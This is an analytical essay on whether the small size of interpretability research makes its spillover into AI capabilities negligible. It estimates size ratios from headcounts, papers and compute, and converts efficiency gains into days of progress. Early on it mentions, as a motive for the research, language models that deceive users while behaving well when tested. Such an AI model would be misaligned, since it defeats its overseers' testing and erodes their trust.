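# Does the small size of interpretability research make its contribution to AI capabilities negligible?

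## What the argument says and where it comes from

Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal computations. Training produces these computations by adjusting the network's parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers, until its outputs are right. This gives developers a working system but no description of how it works. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms a trained network has learned.

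Many people do interpretability research for safety. A model that deceives its users may behave well whenever anyone tests it, so researchers hope to catch the deception by inspecting the model's computations. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also mentions uses in explaining decisions where the law requires an explanation, and in biology, where networks make good predictions about DNA and proteins from patterns that humans struggle to understand.

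Capabilities research aims to make AI systems perform better or cost less to train and run. A good example is the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. In a transformer, each word of a passage can draw information directly from other words, however far away they are. Earlier designs mostly processed a passage one word at a time. Most large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are transformers.

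Interpretability researchers at Anthropic found small components inside transformers, which they named induction heads, that continue repeated patterns. Suppose a document gives someone's first name and surname near the top. When the first name appears again, an induction head finds the earlier occurrence and makes the word that followed it a more likely prediction. This is part of how a language model picks up patterns from the text in front of it without further training. The discovery helps safety researchers describe how models work, but it can also serve as a specification for rivals to the transformer, since a new architecture should be able to do the same thing. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* points out that designers of rival architectures have used the finding this way.

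Interpretability research overlaps with capabilities research because understanding a system generally makes it easier to improve. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan (2023) compare this relationship to the one between biology and medicine. The capability progress that interpretability research causes is its spillover, and the question is whether that spillover matters.

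### The argument in steps

One answer is that the spillover is too small to matter, because the field that produces it is small. Written out as premises and a conclusion:

1. Capabilities research is far larger than interpretability research, in people and in computing power.
2. The average interpretability researcher causes no more capability progress than the average capabilities researcher does.
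3. Therefore the spillover from all interpretability research together is a rounding error in total capability progress.

Two quantities carry the argument. The size ratio, *r*, is interpretability effort divided by capabilities effort. The spillover rate, *σ*, is the capability progress that comes from an average interpretability researcher, as a multiple of what comes from an average capabilities researcher. If capabilities researchers together produce one unit of progress, interpretability researchers add *rσ* units, and their share of the total is

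*rσ* / (1 + *rσ*),

which is very nearly *rσ* when *rσ* is small. Take *r* = 1/100, a value chosen for easy arithmetic and not as an estimate of the real fields. If interpretability researchers advance capabilities exactly as much as people who do it for a living (*σ* = 1), they account for about 1% of progress. If they are a tenth as effective, they account for about 0.1%. For interpretability to supply a tenth of all progress, *σ* would have to be about 11.

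The argument therefore holds even if interpretability researchers are somewhat better at advancing capabilities than professional capabilities researchers, and it fails only if they are many times better. But *σ* is hard to estimate from a typical researcher because it is an average over the whole field, including its rare great successes. The formula also adds up contributions as if each researcher's output were independent of everyone else's, which it may not be. The returns exponent, *λ*, describes how strongly research speed responds to research effort, and when it is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the speed.

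The main reason given for the claim about output per researcher is that interpretability researchers aren't trying to improve performance. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post argued that getting more performance out of the standard training methods is hard and that many people are already trying, so someone who isn't trying probably won't do it by accident. The commenter would say the same of people who prove theorems about machine learning. Stephen Casper, one of several people whose opinions Hobbhahn and Chan collected, added that many techniques for making networks easier to understand also make them worse at their tasks. Another commenter was unpersuaded and cited nuclear fission, where the physicists who did the early work were not trying to build a weapon.

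I think a weaker point in the premise is that it treats spillover as something an interpretability researcher personally produces.

People outside interpretability do much of the work of turning a finding into a better model. *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”* separates improvements within the current way of building AI, such as better settings for an existing design, from discoveries that lead to a new one. Its author guesses that interpretability contributes little to the first kind, since engineers already try out variations faster than interpretability tools can provide guidance, and is less sure about the second. The post describes a scenario in which an interpretability team publishes a result that happens to be useful for improving performance, and the rest of the field, which had regarded interpretability as an academic curiosity, drops its other work to exploit it. The size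 of the larger field then adds to the spillover. The author also warns that the net effect would be hard to judge, because those engineers would otherwise have been making progress some other way and might even have found the same insight later without interpretability.

### Small in itself, or small beside the safety gain

People who call the spillover negligible can mean two things. One is that it is small in itself, so AI would develop at nearly the same pace without it. The natural measure of this is how many days earlier a given level of AI capability arrives because of the spillover. The other is that it is small compared with the safety gain, so the research is worth doing even if the spillover is real. This is a claim about differential progress, which means advancing safety relative to capabilities.

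The numbered argument supports only the claim that the spillover is small in itself. Getting from there to the comparison takes an estimate of how much good the research does, and a rate of exchange between safety progress and lost time. A commenter on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a 2023 post that warned safety researchers against advancing capabilities, supplied both in a short calculation. It covers all research on existential safety, meaning work to prevent AI from causing a global catastrophe, and has three inputs:

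- *A*, safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers, which the commenter put at 1% or 10% depending on the definition;
- *B*, how much those researchers accelerate capabilities, compared with what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly, put at 10%;
- *C*, how many times worse it is to speed up capabilities by a month than it is good to speed up safety research by a month, put at 10.

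*A* and *B* correspond to *r* and *σ*. Their product gives the spillover relative to capability progress, and multiplying by *C* gives the harm relative to the safety gain. With the commenter's numbers, the harm is 1–10% of the value of the safety work. The commenter then corrected the estimate to nearer 1%, mainly because computing power and other things besides research also bring advanced AI closer.

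Almost everything turns on *B*. The commenter thought that others in the safety community would put it closer to 100%, and for good alignment work (research on making AI systems pursue what their developers intend) closer to ten times. Here is the same calculation with those values:

| *B* | Spillover relative to capability progress (*A* × *B*) | Cost relative to safety gain (*A* × *B* × *C*) |
| --- | --- | --- |
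| 0.1 | 0.1–1% | 1–10% |
| 1 | 1–10% | 10–100% |
| 10 | 10–100% | 1–10 times |

In the middle row, with *A* at 1%, the spillover is only 1% of capability progress but cancels a tenth of the safety gain. With *A* at 10%, the spillover cancels the entire gain. Someone could fairly call the spillover small as a share of capability progress but not relative to the safety gain.

Someone can also think interpretability research is worth doing without thinking its spillover into capabilities is small. Neel Nanda, a mechanistic interpretability researcher who contributed an opinion to Hobbhahn and Chan's post, discussed superposition, the way networks seem to represent more concepts than they have separate units. Nanda thought that understanding it better would be well worth any resulting contribution to capabilities. Conversely, a person who thinks interpretability does nothing for safety would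 see no benefit to outweigh even a tiny spillover. The commenter with the calculation suspected that many objections to safety research rest on this belief, in which case the argument about spillover is irrelevant.

### The discussion in 2023

Earlier in 2023, before this reasoning was applied to interpretability, Paul Christiano used it to defend research on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's judgements of their answers. He expected incidental capability progress from safety research to be a small part of the total, because safety researchers are a small fraction of the people involved, are not trying to accelerate anything, and work in a domain where extra people bring diminishing returns. He allowed that the details of a particular case could overturn this. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes the passage to dispute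 it.

The post's authors replied that if every alignment researcher reasoned this way, the small accelerations would add up. That is a fair reply to a researcher excusing a single project, but it has less force against the numbered argument, which is already about the whole field's combined effect.

In a post published on 21 April 2023, Hobbhahn and Chan asked which mechanistic interpretability findings researchers should make public. They concluded that no general answer exists, but advised researchers to show work with high potential for capabilities to a few trusted people first and to publish the rest widely. They also described three ways interpretability research could spill over into capabilities.

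The most obvious route from interpretability research to capabilities is a direct insight, where an attempt to make a network more interpretable also makes it more capable. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no case where this had happened. Their closest example was SoLU, a change to a network's internal arithmetic that made the network somewhat easier to interpret with almost no loss in performance.

Interpretability can also motivate other people's new work. Two capabilities papers cited the research on induction heads as a core motivation, and their authors confirmed this. It is harder to say how much credit interpretability deserves here, because capabilities researchers came up with the new design and built it.

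The remaining route is faster iteration. Suppose a tool could reliably show whether a network has learned a particular concept. Engineers trying to teach the network that concept could check after each attempt and waste less time. Spillover of this kind grows with the number of people who use the tool. If *r* is 1/100 and interpretability research makes every capabilities researcher 1% more productive, the extra output equals that of a capabilities workforce as large as the whole interpretability field, so *σ* is 1. If the gain is 10%, *σ* is 10. This can happen even if no interpretability researcher is good at capabilities research.

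The size argument appears in the comments, where one commenter wrote that "there are so few people working on interp", and so many on capabilities, that publishing looks very good for relative progress. The commenter said that anyone who disagreed would need a strong argument that interpretability specifically helps capabilities, and thought that the existing arguments were weak and that the record did not support them. The claim was about relative progress from the start. If a finding helps both fields by the same absolute amount, the proportional gain is much larger for the small one. This does not mean that safety research will be ready in time, which depends on how much of it remains to be done.

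Richard, a contributor who gave only a first name, favoured publishing almost all mechanistic interpretability work and thought many other things were more worrying than its contribution to capabilities. He suspected that the people who objected were following a rule against contributing to capabilities more than estimating consequences.

Commenters disagreed partly about what counts as small. One doubted that Gwern, a widely read writer on AI, accounted for even 0.1% of the variation in capabilities. Another answered that almost no individual does, and that publishing norms could still change the speed of capabilities progress by about 10%. The second commenter did not derive that figure. With *r* at 1/100, interpretability alone could produce an effect of that size only if *σ* were around 10, so anyone who accepts both numbers must reject the claim about output per researcher.

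In the post, Hobbhahn and Chan also gave a reason to doubt the appeal to the record. They thought a finding's usefulness for capabilities probably rises in proportion to its usefulness for alignment. If so, the lack of past spillover might only mean that interpretability was not yet good enough to be useful for anything. Lucius, another contributor, thought that proper alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write one about as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 by hand, without any training. He expected that much insight to carry a high risk of massive capability gains. Nanda likewise attributed the field's small impact so far, on both capabilities and alignment, to researchers not being very good at interpretability yet. On this view, *σ* is not constant, so a value measured while the field was struggling is a poor guide to what would happen if the field succeeded.

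Nate Soares, also a contributor, would have liked a large interpretability community that shared its research internally but not with the wider world. The essay *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, from the same spring, praises interpretability research but stresses that there are tradeoffs.

The main reply to the size argument is that the number of researchers is the wrong measure of their contribution. Hobbhahn and Chan observe that the impact of findings is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few findings account for much of the total. Most insights change little, for alignment or for capabilities, while the transformer changed the whole field. They imagine a breakthrough on superposition that greatly improves researchers' ability to understand language models and also leads to designs that need a tenth of the computing power. One such result could outweigh years of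 ordinary output from a much larger group, and there would have been no warning in the years before it. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore advise a researcher who has published five minor findings without harm not to assume that a major one will also be harmless. They add that the benefits to safety are heavy-tailed too, which makes the argument hard to evaluate in practice.

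## How many people and how much compute each side has

The size ratio is within a factor of about two of the illustrative 1/100 in most counts of people and papers, but usually much lower in counts of computing power. That gap matters more in 2026 than it did in 2023, because AI systems now do part of the research at the largest companies, and how much they do depends on how many chips a company can pay for.

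### Interpretability researchers and their papers

The newest figures cover ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences, which accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and the middle of 2026. A language model classified the papers by title and abstract and labeled 657 as interpretability work relevant to AI safety, or one for every 84 other papers. Interpretability's current share is probably higher, because safety papers of all kinds grew from 0.3% of the total in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. If interpretability supplied 28% of safety papers in 2026, as it did over the whole period, there was one interpretability paper that year for every 42 others.

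The staff counts are a year older. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese listed the organisations that do technical AI safety research and estimated their staff in full-time equivalents (two people working half-time count as one). The total was about 600. Ten of the organisations are labelled "interpretability", and their staff add up to 122. Anthropic has 40 of these, the interpretability company Goodfire 29, the research group Transluce 15, David Bau's university group 12, and six smaller groups the remaining 26.

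These numbers are rough. McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what he called an intuitive guess. He also gave each organisation only one label, which causes errors in both directions. All 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, though the company also does other safety research, while Google DeepMind's 30 are labelled miscellaneous despite its mechanistic interpretability team. One commenter noticed that McAleese had consistently revised earlier years' figures upward, and suggested that the current total was probably 50–100% too low. The same correction would raise 122 to between 183 and 244. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda, also said that mechanistic interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

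The two kinds of count show different trends. McAleese found that technical safety staff grew by 21% a year, and a commenter estimated 30–40% for capabilities researchers. If interpretability grew at the same rate as the rest of safety, *r* would fall by 7–14% a year. But the conference figures show safety's share rising steeply. The trends probably differ because McAleese's list mostly covers organisations and groups dedicated to safety, while much of the growth in papers came from elsewhere. Of 954 safety papers from the 2026 conferences, only 150 had a traceable link to a known safety organisation or funder. The 122 are therefore the core of the field, and a larger number of academics work on interpretability outside that core.

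*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Nineteen of them, or 24%, were on mechanistic interpretability, more than on any other topic except improving human feedback, which had 31. This share is close to the 20% that McAleese's staff numbers imply. It may overstate interpretability's share of the companies' safety work, because the count leaves out unpublished research and Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability relatively unproblematic to publish.

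Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks scientific publications, put safety at 2% of AI research, Semafor reported in 2024. The Observatory's figures for the Chinese Academy of Sciences give a similar share. *The state of global AI research* reports that the academy released nearly 20,000 AI articles between 2017 and 2022, and the Observatory credits it with 494 safety articles between 2019 and 2024, or about 2.5% if the two periods were similar. If interpretability makes up 24% of the 2%, it accounts for about one AI paper in 210. The 24% is based on company papers and the 2% on all papers, so this estimate gives only the order of magnitude.

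The count also depends on what is classed as safety. The Observatory wrote its own definition because it found no widely accepted one. The definition is evidently broad, since Carnegie Mellon University alone has 646 safety articles under it. That is eight times as many as Delaney and colleagues found at three leading AI companies, though the Observatory's count covers a longer period.

Explainable AI makes it harder to decide what counts as interpretability research. This academic field tries to give reasons for a system's individual decisions, such as why a bank's model refused someone a loan. Many of its methods don't involve examining the model's internals. Researchers change the input slightly and measure how the output changes, to find which parts of the input mattered. This work isn't interpretability if the term means examining internal computations, but many people would call it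 that anyway. Including it would raise *r*, perhaps by a lot. It would also lower the average spillover rate, *σ*, since a better explanation of a loan refusal is unlikely to help anyone build a stronger language model.

### Whom to count as a capabilities researcher

The broadest comparison group is everyone who does machine-learning research. The three conferences accepted 12,249 papers in 2025. Assuming one researcher per paper, McAleese's count of 122 interpretability researchers is almost exactly 1/100 of the total. The match to 1/100 is partly luck, because papers usually have several authors and many authors have several papers. If each paper represented three different researchers, the ratio would be 1/300, and if there were 244 interpretability researchers and one researcher per paper, it would be 1/50.

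A narrower choice is the research staff of the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. Much published machine learning has little effect on those models, so this group is closer to what people worry about. It still includes a variety of jobs. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's report on how its staff use AI, counts every member of the research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Only some of them invent algorithms and architectures, the work that an insight from interpretability would most plausibly improve.

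The numerator should then also count only interpretability researchers inside the labs. McAleese's figure of 40 at Anthropic plus the eight people who built Google DeepMind's main set of interpretability tools makes about 50. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that the labs have 5,000 capabilities researchers between them, 1,000 of whom work on algorithms and architectures. That makes *r* 1/100 for all capabilities researchers and 1/20 for the narrower group.

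The choice of denominator doesn't affect the size argument, as long as *σ* is measured against the same people. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 machine-learning researchers cause all the progress, and 100 interpretability researchers each cause as much as the average member of the 10,000. Measured against the 10,000, *r* is 1/100 and *σ* is 1. Measured against the 1,000, *r* is 1/10, but *σ* is only 0.1 because those researchers cause ten times as much progress on average as the full 10,000, so *rσ* is 1/100 either way.

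Someone who thinks an interpretability researcher helps capabilities about as much as a frontier lab engineer does would be mixing the two if they then divided by everyone who publishes on machine learning. In the example, they would get a spillover of 1% when the right answer is 10%. Many informal versions of the argument are vague enough to allow this mistake, because the large headcounts come from the whole field while people's intuitions about *σ* come from the labs.

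Some researchers also belong on both sides. Delaney and colleagues note that safety and capabilities research have no clear boundary. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which began as a safety technique and made models more helpful to users.

### Computing power and money

AI researchers usually need chips to test their ideas. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers had at the end of 2025, measured in the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. The median estimates are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. The total is about 6.1 million, with wide uncertainty. Google DeepMind's figure, for example, could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

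Some of this computing power goes to running finished models for customers rather than to research. OpenAI divided its 2025 computing power roughly evenly between the two uses. If the other four labs did the same, the five had about 3 million chips for research and training. Interpretability would need 30,000 chips running all year to have 1% of that, or about 250 for each of the 122 people McAleese counted.

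Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10–15% of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five labs together probably had less than half. Dividing by the world total would therefore make *r* even smaller, though many of the other chips aren't used for research.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Only about 10% went on the final training runs for its released models. Most of the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. Denain and Wu found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, where final runs took 23% and 12%. Comparing an interpretability project with the cost of training one model therefore leaves out most of the compute that capabilities research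 uses.

Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's set of tools for studying its Gemma 2 language models, shows how large the difference can be. The tools are sparse autoencoders, small networks that break down a model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. One feature might respond to idioms. The team recorded the activity of Gemma 2 models as they processed billions of words and word fragments, stored about 20 pebibytes of these recordings, and trained more than 400 autoencoders on them. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) puts the computing power used at about 15% of what it took to train Gemma 2 9B, one of the models studied. By this measure, *r* is about 1/7, and interpretability seems to use a lot of computing power.

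However, Gemma 2 9B is a small model. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, give another comparison, saying that the project took over 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. Training GPT-3 required about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, so Gemma Scope required about 6 × 10²². A rough conversion to money follows from the assumptions that Denain and Wu use for ordinary training runs:

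- a chip that can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at most, and achieves 15–35% of that in practice;
- a price of $1.50–3.00 per chip per hour.

Gemma Scope then used between 50,000 and 120,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $75,000 to $350,000. Storage would add to this, although Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing the recordings for 10–100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than generating them again. OpenAI's 2024 research and development budget was 14,000 to 67,000 times Gemma Scope's compute cost. At least 140 projects of that size in a year would be needed to reach 1% of OpenAI's budget.

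We can estimate compute for the whole field using generous assumptions. Eight people built Gemma Scope, using chip-hours equal to 6 to 13 chips running for a year. If all 122 of McAleese's researchers used chips at that rate, they would need 90 to 200 chips running year-round. Multiplying by ten allows for the possibility that interpretability researchers, like OpenAI, spend ten times as much on research overall as on final runs. Multiplying by another five accounts for growth, since Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes for the successor, Gemma Scope 2, roughly five times as much data as for the original. The result is 4,400 to 10,000 chips, compared with the labs' 3 million, so *r* is between 1/700 and 1/300.

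The growth may not continue, because the team wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had made fundamental research on such tools a lower priority. But interpretability teams inside the labs may use much more compute than these public releases suggest.

Interpretability is also small when measured by funding. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that tens of millions of dollars went into interpretability after early successes in finding features. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing power for 2026. If half of this goes to research, as in 2025, $50 million for interpretability would be 1/500 of what one company spends on research computing in one year.

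Interpretability's influence may not be as small as its share of computing power. Delaney and colleagues point out that improving interpretability techniques does not require the largest models, which is one reason they think universities are well suited to the work. If the field has few chips because it needs few, its spillover per chip-hour could be well above average, so a low *r* in computing power could come with a higher *σ*. Still, some researchers need more computing power than they have. Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope because the cost of training a full set of autoencoders was limiting research outside industry.

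### When AI systems do the research

Headcount was a reasonable measure of research effort when people did nearly all the work, but at OpenAI they no longer do. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of human labour. These agents carry out tasks such as writing code and monitoring training runs. Before June, their total running time was less than the human staff's working time.

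To see how this affects *r*, suppose an agent's workday is worth a fraction *q* of a human's, and a researcher uses *a* agent-workdays per day. The researcher then supplies 1 + *qa* days of labour per day, which is 4.1 if *a* is 3.1 and *q* is 1. If every capabilities researcher worked this way and no interpretability researcher had agents, a ratio of 1/100 in people would become 1/410 in labour. If an agent's day were worth only a quarter of a person's, the ratio would be about 1/180. If both sides had the same agents, it would stay at 1/100.

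So the headcount is misleading only when access to agents is unequal, and access depends largely on money. The median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by agent usage, used more than $600 of computing power a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. A researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, it would cost $18 million to give McAleese's 122 people the median amount and $214 million to give them the 90th-percentile amount. A field that has attracted tens of millions of dollars could afford the first but probably not the second, except for teams inside a wealthy lab.

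Usage has kept rising. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson) measured it by value at the same customer prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI's heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day. If running time grew in proportion to spending, three doublings would raise 3.1 agent-workdays to about 25. The number of people would then hardly affect *r*, which would approach the ratio of the two sides' spending on agents.

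Computing power also limits research because agents need chips for their experiments as well as for their own operation. OpenAI calls it a gating factor for progress that may become more important as other bottlenecks diminish. Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, and the company noted that its supply of chips had also grown a lot. *Import AI 481* (Clark, 2026) describes FrontierML, a benchmark that gives agents $10, $50 or $200 to spend on training and data for a machine-learning task. Stronger agents reliably produced better results with more money, so research output rose with no increase in the number of human researchers.

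People still matter for some parts of the work. Udinmwen reported that agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. But they failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, which means running finished models. In OpenAI's earlier data, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. If the important spillover comes from a person noticing something important about how networks work, the number of people who might notice it is still informative.

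A lab can also move agents and chips between projects much faster than it can retrain staff. In August 2026 OpenAI placed security restrictions on its Astra model. Within a week, the chips assigned to one kind of training experiment on Astra-class models fell by 59%, and increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop. A company that gave a tenth of its research agents to interpretability could raise *r* for agent labour to 1/9 without hiring anyone. Any current value of *r* is therefore a less reliable forecast than it would have been when a field took years to train its researchers.

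### The ratios compared

| What the ratio divides | *r* | Date | Source | Compared with 1/100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power for Gemma Scope, by that for training Gemma 2 9B | 1/7 | 2024 | Google DeepMind | 15 times larger |
| Interpretability papers, by all other papers at three conferences, if interpretability kept its usual share of safety papers | 1/42 | 2026 | Conference proceedings | 2.4 times larger |
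| The same, from actual counts for the whole period | 1/84 | 2019–2026 | Conference proceedings | 1.2 times larger |
| Interpretability staff, by one researcher per accepted paper | 1/100 | 2025 | McAleese; conference proceedings | Equal |
| Interpretability's share of company safety papers, times safety's share of AI papers | 1/210 | 2024 | Delaney and colleagues; Semafor | 2.1 times smaller |
| Staff as above, with 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday on the capabilities side only | 1/410 | 2025–2026 | McAleese; OpenAI | 4.1 times smaller |
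| $50 million for interpretability, by half of OpenAI's computing budget | 1/500 | 2026 | *The Story So Far*; Epoch AI | 5 times smaller |
| Generous estimate of interpretability's chips, by five labs' research chips | 1/700 to 1/300 | End of 2025 | Lieberum and colleagues; Epoch AI | 3 to 7 times smaller |
| Cost of computing power for Gemma Scope, by OpenAI's for all research and development | 1/67,000 to 1/14,000 | 2024 | Lieberum and colleagues; Denain and Wu | 140 to 670 times smaller |

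The first and last rows describe a single project, so neither is an estimate for the field. Among the others, 1/100 is a fair round figure for people and papers, but it probably overstates interpretability's share of computing power. *r* could be several times larger than 1/100 for the people whose work most resembles a conceptual advance. For example, the invented headcounts for algorithm researchers gave 1/20.

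## How a share of effort becomes a change in speed

A field with 1% more researchers usually moves less than 1% faster, and the returns exponent *λ* describes how much less. Suppose each interpretability researcher counts as *σ* extra capabilities researchers. The spillover then makes the capabilities field larger by a factor of 1 + *σr*, and faster by a factor of

(1 + *σr*)^*λ*.

If *λ* is 0.5, a field has to quadruple in size to double its speed. With *r* = 0.01 again and *σ* = 1, the speed is then the square root of 1.01, or about 1.005. In one year the field covers what would otherwise have taken a year and 1.8 days.

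| *σ* | Relative speed (*λ* = 0.5) | Days gained per year (*λ* = 0.5) | Days gained per year (*λ* = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.0005 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1.005 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 1.049 | 18 | 37 |

A small gain is very nearly *λσr*, so an error in any of the three numbers changes the result proportionally. Estimates of *r* for the whole field differ by a factor of more than ten, and *λ* presumably lies between 0 and 1, but the arithmetic puts no limit on *σ*. At *λ* = 0.5, a gain of 30 days a year would need a *σ* of about 17. A reader who is sure that *σ* is below 1 can put the spillover at a couple of days a year, but without that confidence, the size ratio is of very little help in estimating it.

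*λ* is below 1 because research is hard to divide among more people. A factory that doubles its workers and machines can make twice as much of the same product. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) points out that doubling the inputs to research doesn't guarantee twice the progress, because a second copy of the same paper is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if the field can split its work into different useful pieces and put the results back together. Some pieces also have to wait for others, such as an experiment whose design depends on the result of the last one.

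The value of 0.5 is only an illustration. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses *λ* in a model of AI research but notes that we can estimate it from historical data only in combination with other parameters, such as how quickly ideas become harder to find. Trammell suggests an experiment that could separate *λ* from these parameters. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measure how much progress each group makes in a fixed time.

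*λ* may also be the wrong discount here. It reflects duplication among people doing similar work, and someone studying the inside of a network for safety reasons is less likely to repeat a capabilities project. If interpretability researchers duplicated nothing, their output would add to everyone else's and the gain would be *σr*, which is 3.7 days a year for *σ* = 1 (last column of the table). So the choice of *λ* changes the answer by a factor of two, which is small compared with the uncertainty about *σ*.

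### Why a head start shrinks

The formula gives a speed at one moment. To find out how much earlier a given level of capability arrives, we need to know what happens to a gain as the field grows. Economists use a research production function for this, which goes back to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, take it as their starting point for AI. It can be written as

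d*A*/d*t* = *θL*^*λ* *A*^*φ*.

*A* is algorithmic efficiency, which goes up when developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level. For example, according to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. *L* is the number of researchers, and *θ* is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent *φ* describes how past progress affects new progress. If it is below 1, each further percentage improvement takes more research than the one before. Tadepalli mentions removing duplicated text from training data as an easy gain that developers have already used up.

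Moving the *A* terms to one side gives

*A*^(−*φ*) d*A* = *θL*^*λ* d*t*.

The total of the left side depends only on the starting and target values of *A*. Reaching a given level of efficiency therefore takes a fixed amount of research, and the field does *θL*^*λ* of it per day. Suppose an interpretability finding saves the field ten days of work at its present size. If the field is ten times larger when it reaches the target, it would have done that work in 10 × (1/10)^*λ* days, or about three days if *λ* is 0.5. In general, a time shift is multiplied by (old effort / new effort)^*λ*, whatever the value of *φ*.

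This limits how much small gains can accumulate. Tadepalli's baseline has research staff growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year, based on headcounts at frontier labs. If spillover continues every year at *σ* = 1 and *r* = 0.01, the days gained in earlier years shrink as new ones are added. However long this continues, the total lead is at most ln(1 + *σr*) divided by the field's growth rate, or about four days. For *σ* = 10, the limit is about 40 days. The limit is higher when the field grows more slowly. At 35% a year, it is 12 days for *σ* = 1.

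However, all of this assumes that the field grows on a fixed schedule, for example because companies hire people and buy chips at a certain rate. If growth comes from better AI instead, *L* depends on *A* in the equation. An insight that brings a stronger model forward by ten days then also lets the agents running on that model start their research ten days earlier, so their discoveries come ten days earlier too and the lead stays at ten days.

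Actual growth is a mixture of both, because a lab gets more agent labour by buying chips and by improving the agents. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index has raised AI research productivity by about 9% since coding agents came out. If the figure were 15%, progress would start to accelerate without any added people or chips. They think it has been rising. So the rule that ten days become three probably understates how much of a current spillover would survive, and it will become less reliable if AI takes over more of the research.

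### What an efficiency gain is worth in days

It is often more natural to think of spillover as an improvement than as a number of extra researchers. Suppose an interpretability finding leads to a design that gets 10% more out of the same training compute. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every *D* days, the field would have made that improvement anyway in

*D* × log₂(1.1) = 0.1375 × *D* days.

A commonly used doubling time is eight months, from the research behind Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*. At that rate, the 10% gain is worth about 33 days. The February 2026 post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites two other estimates. Amodei guessed in 2025 that efficiency was growing about fourfold a year, or doubling every six months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) used the falling prices of openly available models to estimate growth of threefold a year, or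 doubling every seven and a half months.

Epoch AI's figure covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Much recent progress came from later stages, such as training models to reason before they answer. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho considers all of training and gives a best guess of tenfold a year. At that rate, the same 10% gain equals only 15 days of progress. Ho's 80% interval is twofold to fiftyfold a year, or 50 to 9 days, and he says his guess might change from day to day. Labs rarely publish how much compute they used, so every estimate rests on a few models.

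Tadepalli's estimate from October 2026 is newer but lower, at about 2.5-fold a year. It mostly concerns the compute needed to run models rather than train them, because Tadepalli wanted to know how many automated researchers a fixed number of chips could support. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell much faster, by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, among models from 2023 to 2025. These are rates of catching up with earlier models, which a developer can do partly by training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. That doesn't help anyone reach a level that no model has reached before, so Ho's tenfold seems the better current figure for this purpose.

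Even 15 days overstates the time shift, because capability depends on algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, and developers have been increasing both. A lab that misses a 10% efficiency gain can reach the same capability by waiting until the product of the two has grown by 10%. According to Cunningham and colleagues, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, although data since 2024 are scarce. The last column of the table uses 4.5-fold annual growth in compute.

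| Estimate of efficiency growth | Growth per year | 10% gain in days of algorithmic progress | 10% gain in days of total progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, low end | 2× | 50 | 16 |
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 38 | 14 |
| Doubling every eight months | 2.8× | 33 | 14 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 15 | 9 |
| MIRI, low end | 16× | 13 | 8 |
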